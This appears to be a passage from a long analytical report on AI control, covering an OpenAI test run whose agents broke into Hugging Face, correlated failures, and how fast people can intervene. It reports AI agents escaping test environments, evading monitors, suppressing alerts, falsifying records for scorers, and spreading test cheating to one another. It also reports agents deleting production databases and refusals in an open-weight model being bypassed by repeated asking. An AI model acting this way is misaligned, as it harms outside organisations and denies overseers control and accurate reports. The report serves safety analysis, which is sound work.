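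Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames a simpler failure, that nobody was monitoring the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring", he told the magazine. He is right that nobody monitored the tests live, but OpenAI's general security monitor raised an alarm on 27 June, and the run continued anyway.

People also disagree about how serious the incidents were. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), places them at Level 2 on a 0-to-5 loss-of-control scale. On Stix and colleagues' scale, they would probably count only as Deviations, because people contained them and the known losses are far below $1.4 billion. Losses were low partly because of luck. Hugging Face uses AI in its own defences and detected the intruders itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic had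 reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

### A useful warning or a missed one

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and there is a decent case that it was a useful one. Trial and error needs failures like this, which are serious enough to get people's attention but small enough to survive. Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The publicity led Anthropic to discover break-ins it had missed for months. OpenAI paused some training and now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. It has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run.

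It also needs people to act on them in time, which OpenAI did not do. Its staff had evidence of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. They could have stopped the tests on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, and kept them stopped until they understood what the agents were doing. Like Waymo's repairs for construction zones, OpenAI's repair in early July fixed only the faults it had found, and the agents had found others by the day after the tests resumed.

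OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after seeing what the agents had done. Even an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

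These incidents don't prove that learning from failure can't work. A company can give its on-call staff better instructions much more easily than it can solve alignment. But the incidents do count against the idea, which supporters of iterative deployment often seem to assume, that seeing a fault is the hard part. People saw this fault three times, but they had nobody who would connect the observations and had a reason to stop.

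Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try as hard as they can to find new holes. She wants research into how to stop models from wanting to cheat, and minimum standards for every company.

Cotra, speaking for herself, has gone further. She thinks the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, and she is not sure that people will get another warning this clear. The halfway figure is only an impression, and the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of planning to take over OpenAI. Her doubt about future warnings is better founded, because in trying to deceive an automatic scorer, the agents were learning to falsify the records that a human investigator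 would read.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The state alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

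OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The reply is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins. But a problem that every lab shares is a reason for common rules, and does not explain why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June.

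The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without details, because it could include minor cases that OpenAI stopped at once as well as ones like the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases across several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. METR collected them for a study of agents in use at AI companies in February and March, before the July attack. The two counts use different definitions, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, if a single developer had more than 80 failures in testing, the public record probably leaves out many.

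### Why "before release" may be too late

In these incidents, the tests affected outsiders who had never agreed to take part, although proposals to test AI systems before deployment tend to treat testing as the safe stage. A rule that applied only when OpenAI released a model would not have covered the main model involved, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents had also begun leaving one another messages during training, weeks before the ExploitGym runs that led to the attack.

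Developers test a model to find out what controls it needs, but they already need to control it during the test. Biologists have a similar problem with an unknown pathogen, so they start in a high-security laboratory and relax the precautions once they know more. AISI has drawn much the same lesson. It now wants testers to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

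Developers can do much of this without solving alignment. Before the first run, they can cut the test computers off from every outside network, set up monitoring that can pause the agents, and write down which signs will end the test. They can also give the power to stop it to someone who doesn't need the results. Some tests will be less realistic without the internet, and developers will learn less from them, but that seems worth accepting when a model might break into other companies.

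Internal use needs the same attention as testing. Boone reports that the California complaint cites an OpenAI disclosure from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

After studying agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR (2026) concluded that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. An assessor who examined only models about to be released would not have seen the model that led the attack, but one who visited OpenAI in June and asked the right people might have heard about the messages a team had noticed in May.

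## How does failure change when one system runs in many places?

OpenAI ran every copy of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, yet it took ten days, from 19 to 29 July, to find and shut down the last version of the model. A system that thousands of organisations use is harder to deal with because the same fault can occur everywhere at once, one copy's mistake can spread to others, and customers may have changed their copies without telling the developer.

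### A thousand hospitals

Suppose a thousand hospitals use an AI system to schedule operations. At each hospital, the system has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year, and one team needs a week to repair it. On average, ten hospitals a year will have a failure, but the average doesn't show whether the failures will happen at the same time.

Suppose a thousand hospitals run the same system, and each hospital's system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail each year, at different times, and three repair teams are enough in roughly 99 years out of 100. If one shared fault causes all the failures, which is called a common-cause failure, there is a 99% chance that no system fails in a given year and a 1% chance that all thousand fail together. Doctors then can't send patients to the next hospital, because its system has failed too.

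| | Independent failures | One shared fault | Ten different models, each with its own fault and 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals that fail in a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of any failure in a year | Almost 100% | 1% | About 10% |
| Hospitals that fail together | Usually one | 1,000 | Usually 100 |
| Time three teams need to repair them | A week or less | More than six years | About eight months |

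A good record is much less reassuring when the fault is shared. If failures at a thousand hospitals are independent, ten years without one count as 10,000 trials, so by the rule of three the yearly failure rate per hospital is probably below 0.03%. If a shared fault would make all the hospitals fail together, the same ten years count as only ten trials, and the yearly risk could be as high as 26%.

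Most real systems would have both local and shared faults. If each of a thousand hospitals has a 0.9% annual risk of failure from local problems and a 0.1% annual risk from a shared one, about nine fail in an ordinary year, and managers may reasonably think they know what kind of failures to expect. But there is about a 1% chance that all thousand fail together within ten years.

Running a system in many places can also make a failure more serious. A fault that costs one hospital $2 million is a Deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, well below the limit of $1.4 billion. At a thousand hospitals, the same fault costs $2 billion and exceeds the limit, although no single hospital loses more. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the same problem for banks, where a fleet of agents might cause intolerable losses even if each agent looks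 acceptable.

### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers running its software. The software expected 20 input values and the update supplied 21, which made the computers read the wrong part of their memory and crash. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but it was enough to delay travellers around the world.

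CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. Technicians at first repaired machines by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs three days later. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows installations online had recovered to more than 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update.

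CrowdStrike had stress-tested the feature involved and sent four earlier updates for it that spring without trouble. Although those updates reached a great many machines, they tested the updating process only four times. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the main software, but that choice didn't cover this kind of update. The company now sends such updates to one group of computers at a time and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

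An AI developer could replace a faulty agent on its own servers just as quickly, but customers might still have many different problems to fix.

### When everyone relies on the same model

Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that such reliance can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

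In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate from the same list, so it relies on a ranking with any mistakes the first firm's had. A separate recruiter would assess the remaining candidates independently and probably make different mistakes.

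Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than two firms' recruiters but leaves both firms with worse staff if both adopt it than if neither does. Each firm still does better by adopting it, whatever the other does. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would be better for everyone.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and sources of advice, and proves a limit on the loss. When each firm chooses the source that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the firms could have achieved by choosing their sources together. The guarantee requires advice that is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the advice is systematically biased, the guarantee weakens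 and can disappear.

That is reassuring about hiring but less so about control. In both models the worst possible hire has zero value, whereas an agent that deletes a company's records has a large negative value. The models also measure average value, which was the same in every column of the hospital table.

Monoculture can also harm the people these systems make decisions about. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured this by dividing how often every system fails the same person by how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants independently, all three reject 0.1% of them. If they use identical software, all three reject the same 10%, a hundred times as many.

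In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Systems built on the same underlying model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers. Much depended on how each user adapted the model. Training only a small extra layer on top of it led to more shared failures than retraining the model itself. Two customers of one AI company may therefore have more or less independent failures, depending on how they adapt its model.

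Buying AI models from different companies may not be enough to make their failures independent. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different providers behaved more alike than two weak models from the same provider, and that the capable models' similar behavior didn't correct each other's errors. It is unclear whether this also happens outside simulated markets.

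Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how alike models seem depends partly on the baseline they are compared against. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the hard ones, both will be wrong on 8% of all questions, even if their errors on the hard ones are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This is more telling, for the same reason that identical mistakes make a teacher suspect two pupils of copying.

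For someone planning an emergency response, why the systems fail together hardly matters. If a rare kind of emergency causes every scheduling system to fail, all the hospitals need help at once, even if their systems share no code. The cause matters more for prevention, since switching suppliers won't help with a case that is hard for every system.

### Changes the developer can't see

Customers connect a model to their own data, give it instructions and decide what it may do without asking. Ten yes-or-no settings allow 1,024 possible arrangements, and twenty allow more than a million. The developer can test a few of them, but may not know which ones customers use, particularly if they run the model on their own machines.

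The database agent from earlier is fairly safe at a company that keeps backups where the agent can't reach them. A second company might give the agent an administrator's password to save time. The developer sees the same model and perhaps similar requests from both companies, but only the second could lose all its data. The Anthropic tests that reached real organisations went wrong in a similar way.

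These local differences make it less likely that all copies fail together, but also make a failure harder to repair. Although CrowdStrike could write one correction, recovery time depended on how each customer had set up its computers. Withdrawing an AI model can also cause problems, because some businesses will have built their work around how it behaves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers might cover AI agents, points out that a provider retiring a model could change the risks of many businesses that rely on it at once.

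### Copies that affect one another

In the cases so far, each copy has failed without involving the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between AI systems into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents have compatible goals but get in each other's way, as when a thousand navigation assistants send their drivers down the same side street to avoid a traffic jam. Conflict happens when agents have incompatible goals, such as each securing the same scarce computer memory for its own task. Collusion happens when agents cooperate against people's interests. For example, two shops' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without either shopkeeper asking for it.

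Identical copies of a system may be especially bad at avoiding a traffic jam, because they all pick the same side street. Feedback can make this worse. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes the crash as a forerunner of the risk from AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that errors can pass between agents and that agents built on the same model may fail together, but finds little evidence so far from systems in real use.

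Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents were given programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Vaid counted how many cheated.

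Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check marked as accepted if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted submission that cheated, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer that tested only agents working alone would have had little idea how this model behaves in a team.

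Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating, because they could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share cheating reached only 12%. But warnings need to come early. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

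The habit was fairly easy to break. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. In smaller tests, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, not far above the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

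The study shows that the failure rate of one agent can be a poor guide to the failure rate of a thousand that read each other's work, much as the message board at OpenAI suggested. But about four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the study doesn't show that AI agents in general corrupt one another.

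### Counting misbehaviour in use

Nobody has a full count of how often deployed agents act against their users' wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tries to estimate the trend from public complaints. The researchers collected nearly 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and seemed to report a problem, usually with a screenshot. One AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, and a second scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how convincingly they showed an AI system hiding something or pursuing a goal its user didn't want. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

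The monthly number rose from 65 in the month starting 12 October 2025 to 319 in the month ending 12 March 2026. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3, so people complaining more doesn't fully explain the increase.

Most of the incidents were minor or uncertain. Of the 698, 516 scored the minimum of 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to a popular software project and, when a volunteer rejected the code, published a blog post attacking him. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. A coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing catastrophic and concede that ordinary incompetence may explain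 the worst damage.

The count isn't adjusted for how many people were using agents. If five times as many people were using them in March as in October, incidents would have risen about fivefold without any agent becoming less reliable, and several popular agents came out during those months. The sample also leans towards programmers who use X and like sharing dramatic stories, and it leaves out companies that don't disclose their accidents. Some screenshots may be fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher, which is probably right, but the posts can't show by how much or whether the rate per user is rising. Developers could produce a far better figure because they know how many tasks their agents carry out.

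### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how people use it, ban an abusive customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing the weights permanently removes all of these options. Users can also often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

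The developer can still publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If a million people have the faulty model and 95% of them switch, 50,000 copies remain in use. Anyone who benefits from the fault, such as a criminal who uses the model to write malware, will keep the old version.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its overall score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had unreleased models that reached those scores earlier.

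The gap in hacking ability looks somewhat wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had estimated four to seven months that July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are harder to train for.

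When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, people have perhaps three to ten months before an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, has roughly the same ability. Some dangerous abilities have already reached open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI reported that one such model, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

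Open weights also protect against one kind of common-cause failure, because a company that runs its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or ships a bad update. The flattering GPT-4o update, by contrast, reached everyone because OpenAI controlled every copy.

### Variety and many observers

The hospitals could also choose ten different models, with a hundred hospitals using each. If the models' faults are independent, some group of hospitals will have a failure about once a decade instead of once a century, but each failure will usually affect only a hundred hospitals, and the other nine hundred can help. Smaller, more frequent failures also give people more chances to learn. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed only Windows machines, so organisations that also had Mac or Linux computers still had some working computers.

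Variety has drawbacks. Ten models need ten sets of tests, and some will be worse than the best one. A hospital that chooses the second-best model gives its own patients slightly worse care, while much of the benefit goes to other hospitals. If each hospital decides for itself, most will probably buy the best model, as the firms do in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical model. Variety also helps less if leading models make the same mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sees an advantage for insurers in each provider offering several families of models with different weaknesses, but that protection disappears if customers all move to the newest model.

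Using a system in many places can make its faults easier to find. Suppose a subtle scheduling fault affects every hospital, and the staff at each have a 1% chance of noticing it in any week. A single hospital would need more than a year to have an even chance of finding it. With a thousand hospitals, somebody will almost certainly notice it in the first week. This is roughly how users exposed the fault in the GPT-4o update within days.

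The observers have to be independent as well. If every hospital checks its schedules with the same AI monitor, and the monitor can't detect the fault, a thousand checks are no better than one. Somebody also has to collect the reports, because a nurse who sees one odd schedule will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

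## Can people intervene in time?

Staff at a thousand hospitals may notice a fault, but that helps only if somebody can stop the system before it has done most of its damage. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) doubted that people always could. A car may hit a wall before its driver can react to seeing it. Wiener thought people would have the same trouble with any machine that worked much faster than they did, even if it had a working off switch. He compared its operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. Operators who can't follow what a machine is doing may likewise learn too late that they should have switched it off.

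Norbert Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere, they "had better be quite sure" beforehand that they have given it the goal they really want. This is an early version of the case for solving control problems before deployment.

One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the journal Science that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

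Samuel's reply doesn't answer the point about speed. A program with no will of its own can follow its code millions of times before anyone realises the code is wrong. His premise is also weaker for modern AI, since nobody specifies a language model's behaviour line by line.

### Detection, decision and action

The response time is the time from the start of a failure until somebody stops it. It consists of the time people take to detect the failure, decide what to do and carry out the decision. If the harm builds up at a steady rate:

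harm = rate of harm × (detection time + decision time + action time)

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that handles refunds. In a fast failure, the agent suddenly starts refunding every order. In a slow one, it accepts a few more false claims than it should.

| | Refunds every order | Accepts a few false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm | $50 a second | $200 a day |
| Detection | 1 minute, when the bank sends an alert | 180 days, when an accountant checks the figures |
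| Decision | 20 minutes, while staff look for someone with the authority to stop the agent | 3 days |
| Action | 1 minute | 1 day |
| Total harm | $66,000 | $36,800 |
| Longest step | Decision, 91% of the time | Detection, 98% of the time |

If the shop let any employee decide within a minute to stop the agent, the fast failure would cost $9,000, but the slow one would still cost more than $36,000. If it compared refunds with returned goods every week, the slow failure would cost $2,200, but the fast one would cost as much as before.

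Wiener also gave an example in which the harm develops slowly. The owner of an automated bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles. He could easily have switched off the factory in time if he had compared its output with its sales.

A failure also ends when there is nothing left to damage. If the refund agent's account holds only $5,000, the money is gone after 100 seconds, and cutting the response time from 22 minutes to 11 saves nothing. To lose less, the shop has to respond within 100 seconds or give the agent access to less money beforehand.

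### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

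TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had access to PocketOS's live systems and did all the damage with one command to the company's cloud provider. An engineer watching the screen probably could not have saved even half the data, because the last good moment to intervene was before the agent sent the command. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, but the agent had been able to reach the backups meant to protect it.

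Some deletions take long enough that a person could, in theory, interrupt them. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *I broke something* that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,000 files.

### Two failures on the stock market

Financial markets have dealt with this problem longer than AI companies have. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in one afternoon. About 30 S&P 500 companies lost at least 10% of their value within five minutes, according to Lincoln Daily News.

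During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where they trade, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and that this started the recovery. But CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard. Five seconds is also hardly long enough for a person to read a screen and think, so much of the response probably came from trading programs.

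Still, the pause worked before anyone understood the crash. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page on the website of the CFTC, the American futures regulator, dates the official findings to 30 September, nearly five months later. Wiener had warned that people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it finished.

The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some individual shares, but orders for them went to other trading venues. CME Group reports that Accenture's shares briefly traded for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous and agreed with regulators on a common rule to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

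Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost far more in 2012 because nothing stopped its system automatically. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American market regulator, Knight installed new software on its eight order-routing servers that July, but a technician missed one. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that could no longer detect when an order was complete. When the market opened on 1 August, the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

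Knight lost time at every step:

- **Detection:** From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Nobody had designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- **Decision:** At the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up. But they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while it went on trading.
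- **Action:** One attempted repair removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly. They then began to fail in the same way.

The account where the unwanted shares were piling up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they passed $2 million in about a second. At that rate, even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading in under a minute if it had been able to block orders.

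Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after staff accidentally left test data in a live trading system. It changed that system but did not check whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. American rules already required brokers to set automatic limits in advance, and Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first case under those rules.

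### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can supervise an AI system by approving each action before it happens, monitoring the system as it runs and interrupting it if necessary, or reviewing its work afterwards.

Approval is the safest of these in principle, because a harmful action never starts if the person refuses it. But it is slow. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each request can review 960 in an eight-hour day. The database agent discussed earlier, with its ten million tasks a day, would need more than 10,000 reviewers even if it asked for approval only once per task.

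Approval also tends to become routine. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a person handling 960 a day will see a harmful one about every ten working days. On the other days every request should be approved, which gives the person little practice at spotting harmful ones.

Even a careful person with plenty of time may not judge an AI's work independently. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer reviewing code that an agent has written and explained. The engineer may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is right. Manheim and Homewood go further and argue that watching in real time as an agent changes complex software isn't meaningful supervision, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do.

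Someone who watches a system and can interrupt it, like a driving instructor with a second brake, does well when harm builds up slowly enough to notice and the right response is obvious. Knight's senior staff could see the problem, but the harm built up too quickly and the right response wasn't obvious. OpenAI's difficulty was noticing the problem at all, since its agents had been attacking Hugging Face for about eight days before the company began to stop the tests.

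Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can't prevent the first harm, but it is often the only way to find a slow failure such as the false refunds. Manheim and Homewood point out that a second reviewer can catch what the first missed through carelessness, but that adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them knows enough to recognise the fault.

Nobody outside the AI companies can say how quickly their staff's attention declines. Carlucci and colleagues note that only the companies have the records that would show whether reviews get worse over time. They want the companies to give auditors figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. That seems a modest request, since a company's claim that a human is in the loop is hard to evaluate without them.

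### When a sound safeguard comes too late

In a June 2026 study, Carlucci and colleagues examined how a typical AI company might supervise the coding agents it uses internally. They used methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In one method, analysts map who can give which commands and what information they get back, then look for ways a correct command could still fail.

An order to shut down an AI agent may come too late to prevent harm, even if the person giving it is right and the off switch works. The person may have had to get permission first, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. No part of the system has broken in either case, so testing each part separately would not reveal the problem.

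The researchers used public descriptions of company safeguards, which include a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. Anthropic and OpenAI had described monitors that reviewed an agent's session after it ended, so a warning about some code could arrive after an engineer had accepted it. The researchers also found a named role with the authority to widen an agent's use before an audit, but no named role with the authority to restrict it.

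Safeguards can also weaken gradually. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, review more code without adding reviewers, and grant an agent exceptions so that it can finish its work. Each change may be reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards. A new model can have the same effect immediately if the company still uses monitors it set up for the old one.

This analysis covers a generic company using public documents, so it identifies possible weaknesses without showing how common they are. OpenAI also tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. But the main finding doesn't depend on any one company's arrangements. A developer can have a good monitor, a sensible manager and a working off switch, and still respond too slowly.

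### Limits set in advance

When people can't respond quickly enough, they can decide beforehand what a system may do and let ordinary software enforce those limits. Manheim and Homewood give the example of autopilots, which pilots may use only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions. Similar limits for AI agents have different drawbacks.

| Limit | How it reduces the harm | What it costs |
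|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt, as on a stock exchange | It stops activity at a set warning sign, whether or not anyone is watching | People with good reasons to continue have to wait, and may go somewhere without a halt |
| Spending cap | It fixes the largest possible loss | It blocks legitimate purchases on an unusually busy day |
| Narrow permissions | They keep the agent away from anything it doesn't need | The agent asks for help more often, and someone has to keep the permissions up to date |
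| Delay before an irreversible action | It gives people time to notice and cancel | It slows down every such action, including urgent ones |

A delay would have been especially useful to PocketOS. If its cloud provider had waited two days before erasing deleted databases, the company would have had that long to correct the mistake, instead of nine seconds. But the provider would have had to store data that most customers did want to delete, and a customer trying to remove leaked medical records might not want to wait.

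False alarms are another drawback. If a limit wrongly stopped the database agent once in every 10,000 tasks, its customers would together face 1,000 unnecessary stops a day. If each stop took ten minutes to handle, staff would spend about 167 hours a day on them. Customers would be tempted to loosen the limit, which is the gradual weakening that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

Stopping a system is not always safe, either. A shop can manage for an hour without its refund agent, but switching off the system that runs a hospital's ventilation could endanger patients. Operators of essential systems need a substitute ready before they can rely on an automatic halt.

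### How much has to be ready beforehand

When a failure is fast, people won't have time to intervene, so nearly all the work of control has to happen before deployment. Wiener wanted people to be sure of the machine's purpose, but that is more than is usually necessary. Knight's software and PocketOS's agent both did the wrong thing, yet a working cap would have prevented most of Knight's loss, and backups out of the agent's reach would have made PocketOS's deletion much less serious. Checking that an agent can't reach the backups is also far easier than proving that it will never try to delete anything.

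Wiener's stricter demand does apply to a system that needs dangerous powers to do its job. An AI that balances a power grid from second to second must be able to cut off electricity, so a limit that made blackouts impossible might also make the system useless. The demand also applies to an AI that might actively work against its limits. In both cases, operators need strong evidence about what the system will do. Without it, they have a reason to use something else.

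Slow failures need less preparation. A company can find and fix them after deployment, as long as someone has already decided which figures to check and how often.

Automated supervisors can shorten all three parts of the response time. An AI monitor can check an action before it takes effect and block it in a fraction of a second. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 attempts to cheat. At that rate, a fleet of agents attempting 1,000 harmful actions a day would still get about six past the monitor. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might also share the agent's faults.

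Automated supervision therefore changes the work people have to do before deployment more than it reduces it. They have to test the monitor, decide what it may block and make sure it can do so. At Knight, one part of the order system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it had no way to send that information to the part that was still trading.

A monitor can hold a suspicious deletion until an engineer decides whether to allow it, so only the monitor's first response has to be fast. The hold protects the company's database, and if the monitor was wrong, the company loses perhaps an hour of the agent's work.

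## Who can stop a system that runs in many jurisdictions?

When an AI system's developer, servers and users are in different countries, no one person has authority over the whole system. Several people may each be able to stop part of it, but they answer to different governments. By contrast, when an AI monitor holds back a suspicious deletion, the engineer who decides what happens next usually works for the company whose data is at risk.

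### A cancelled insulin order

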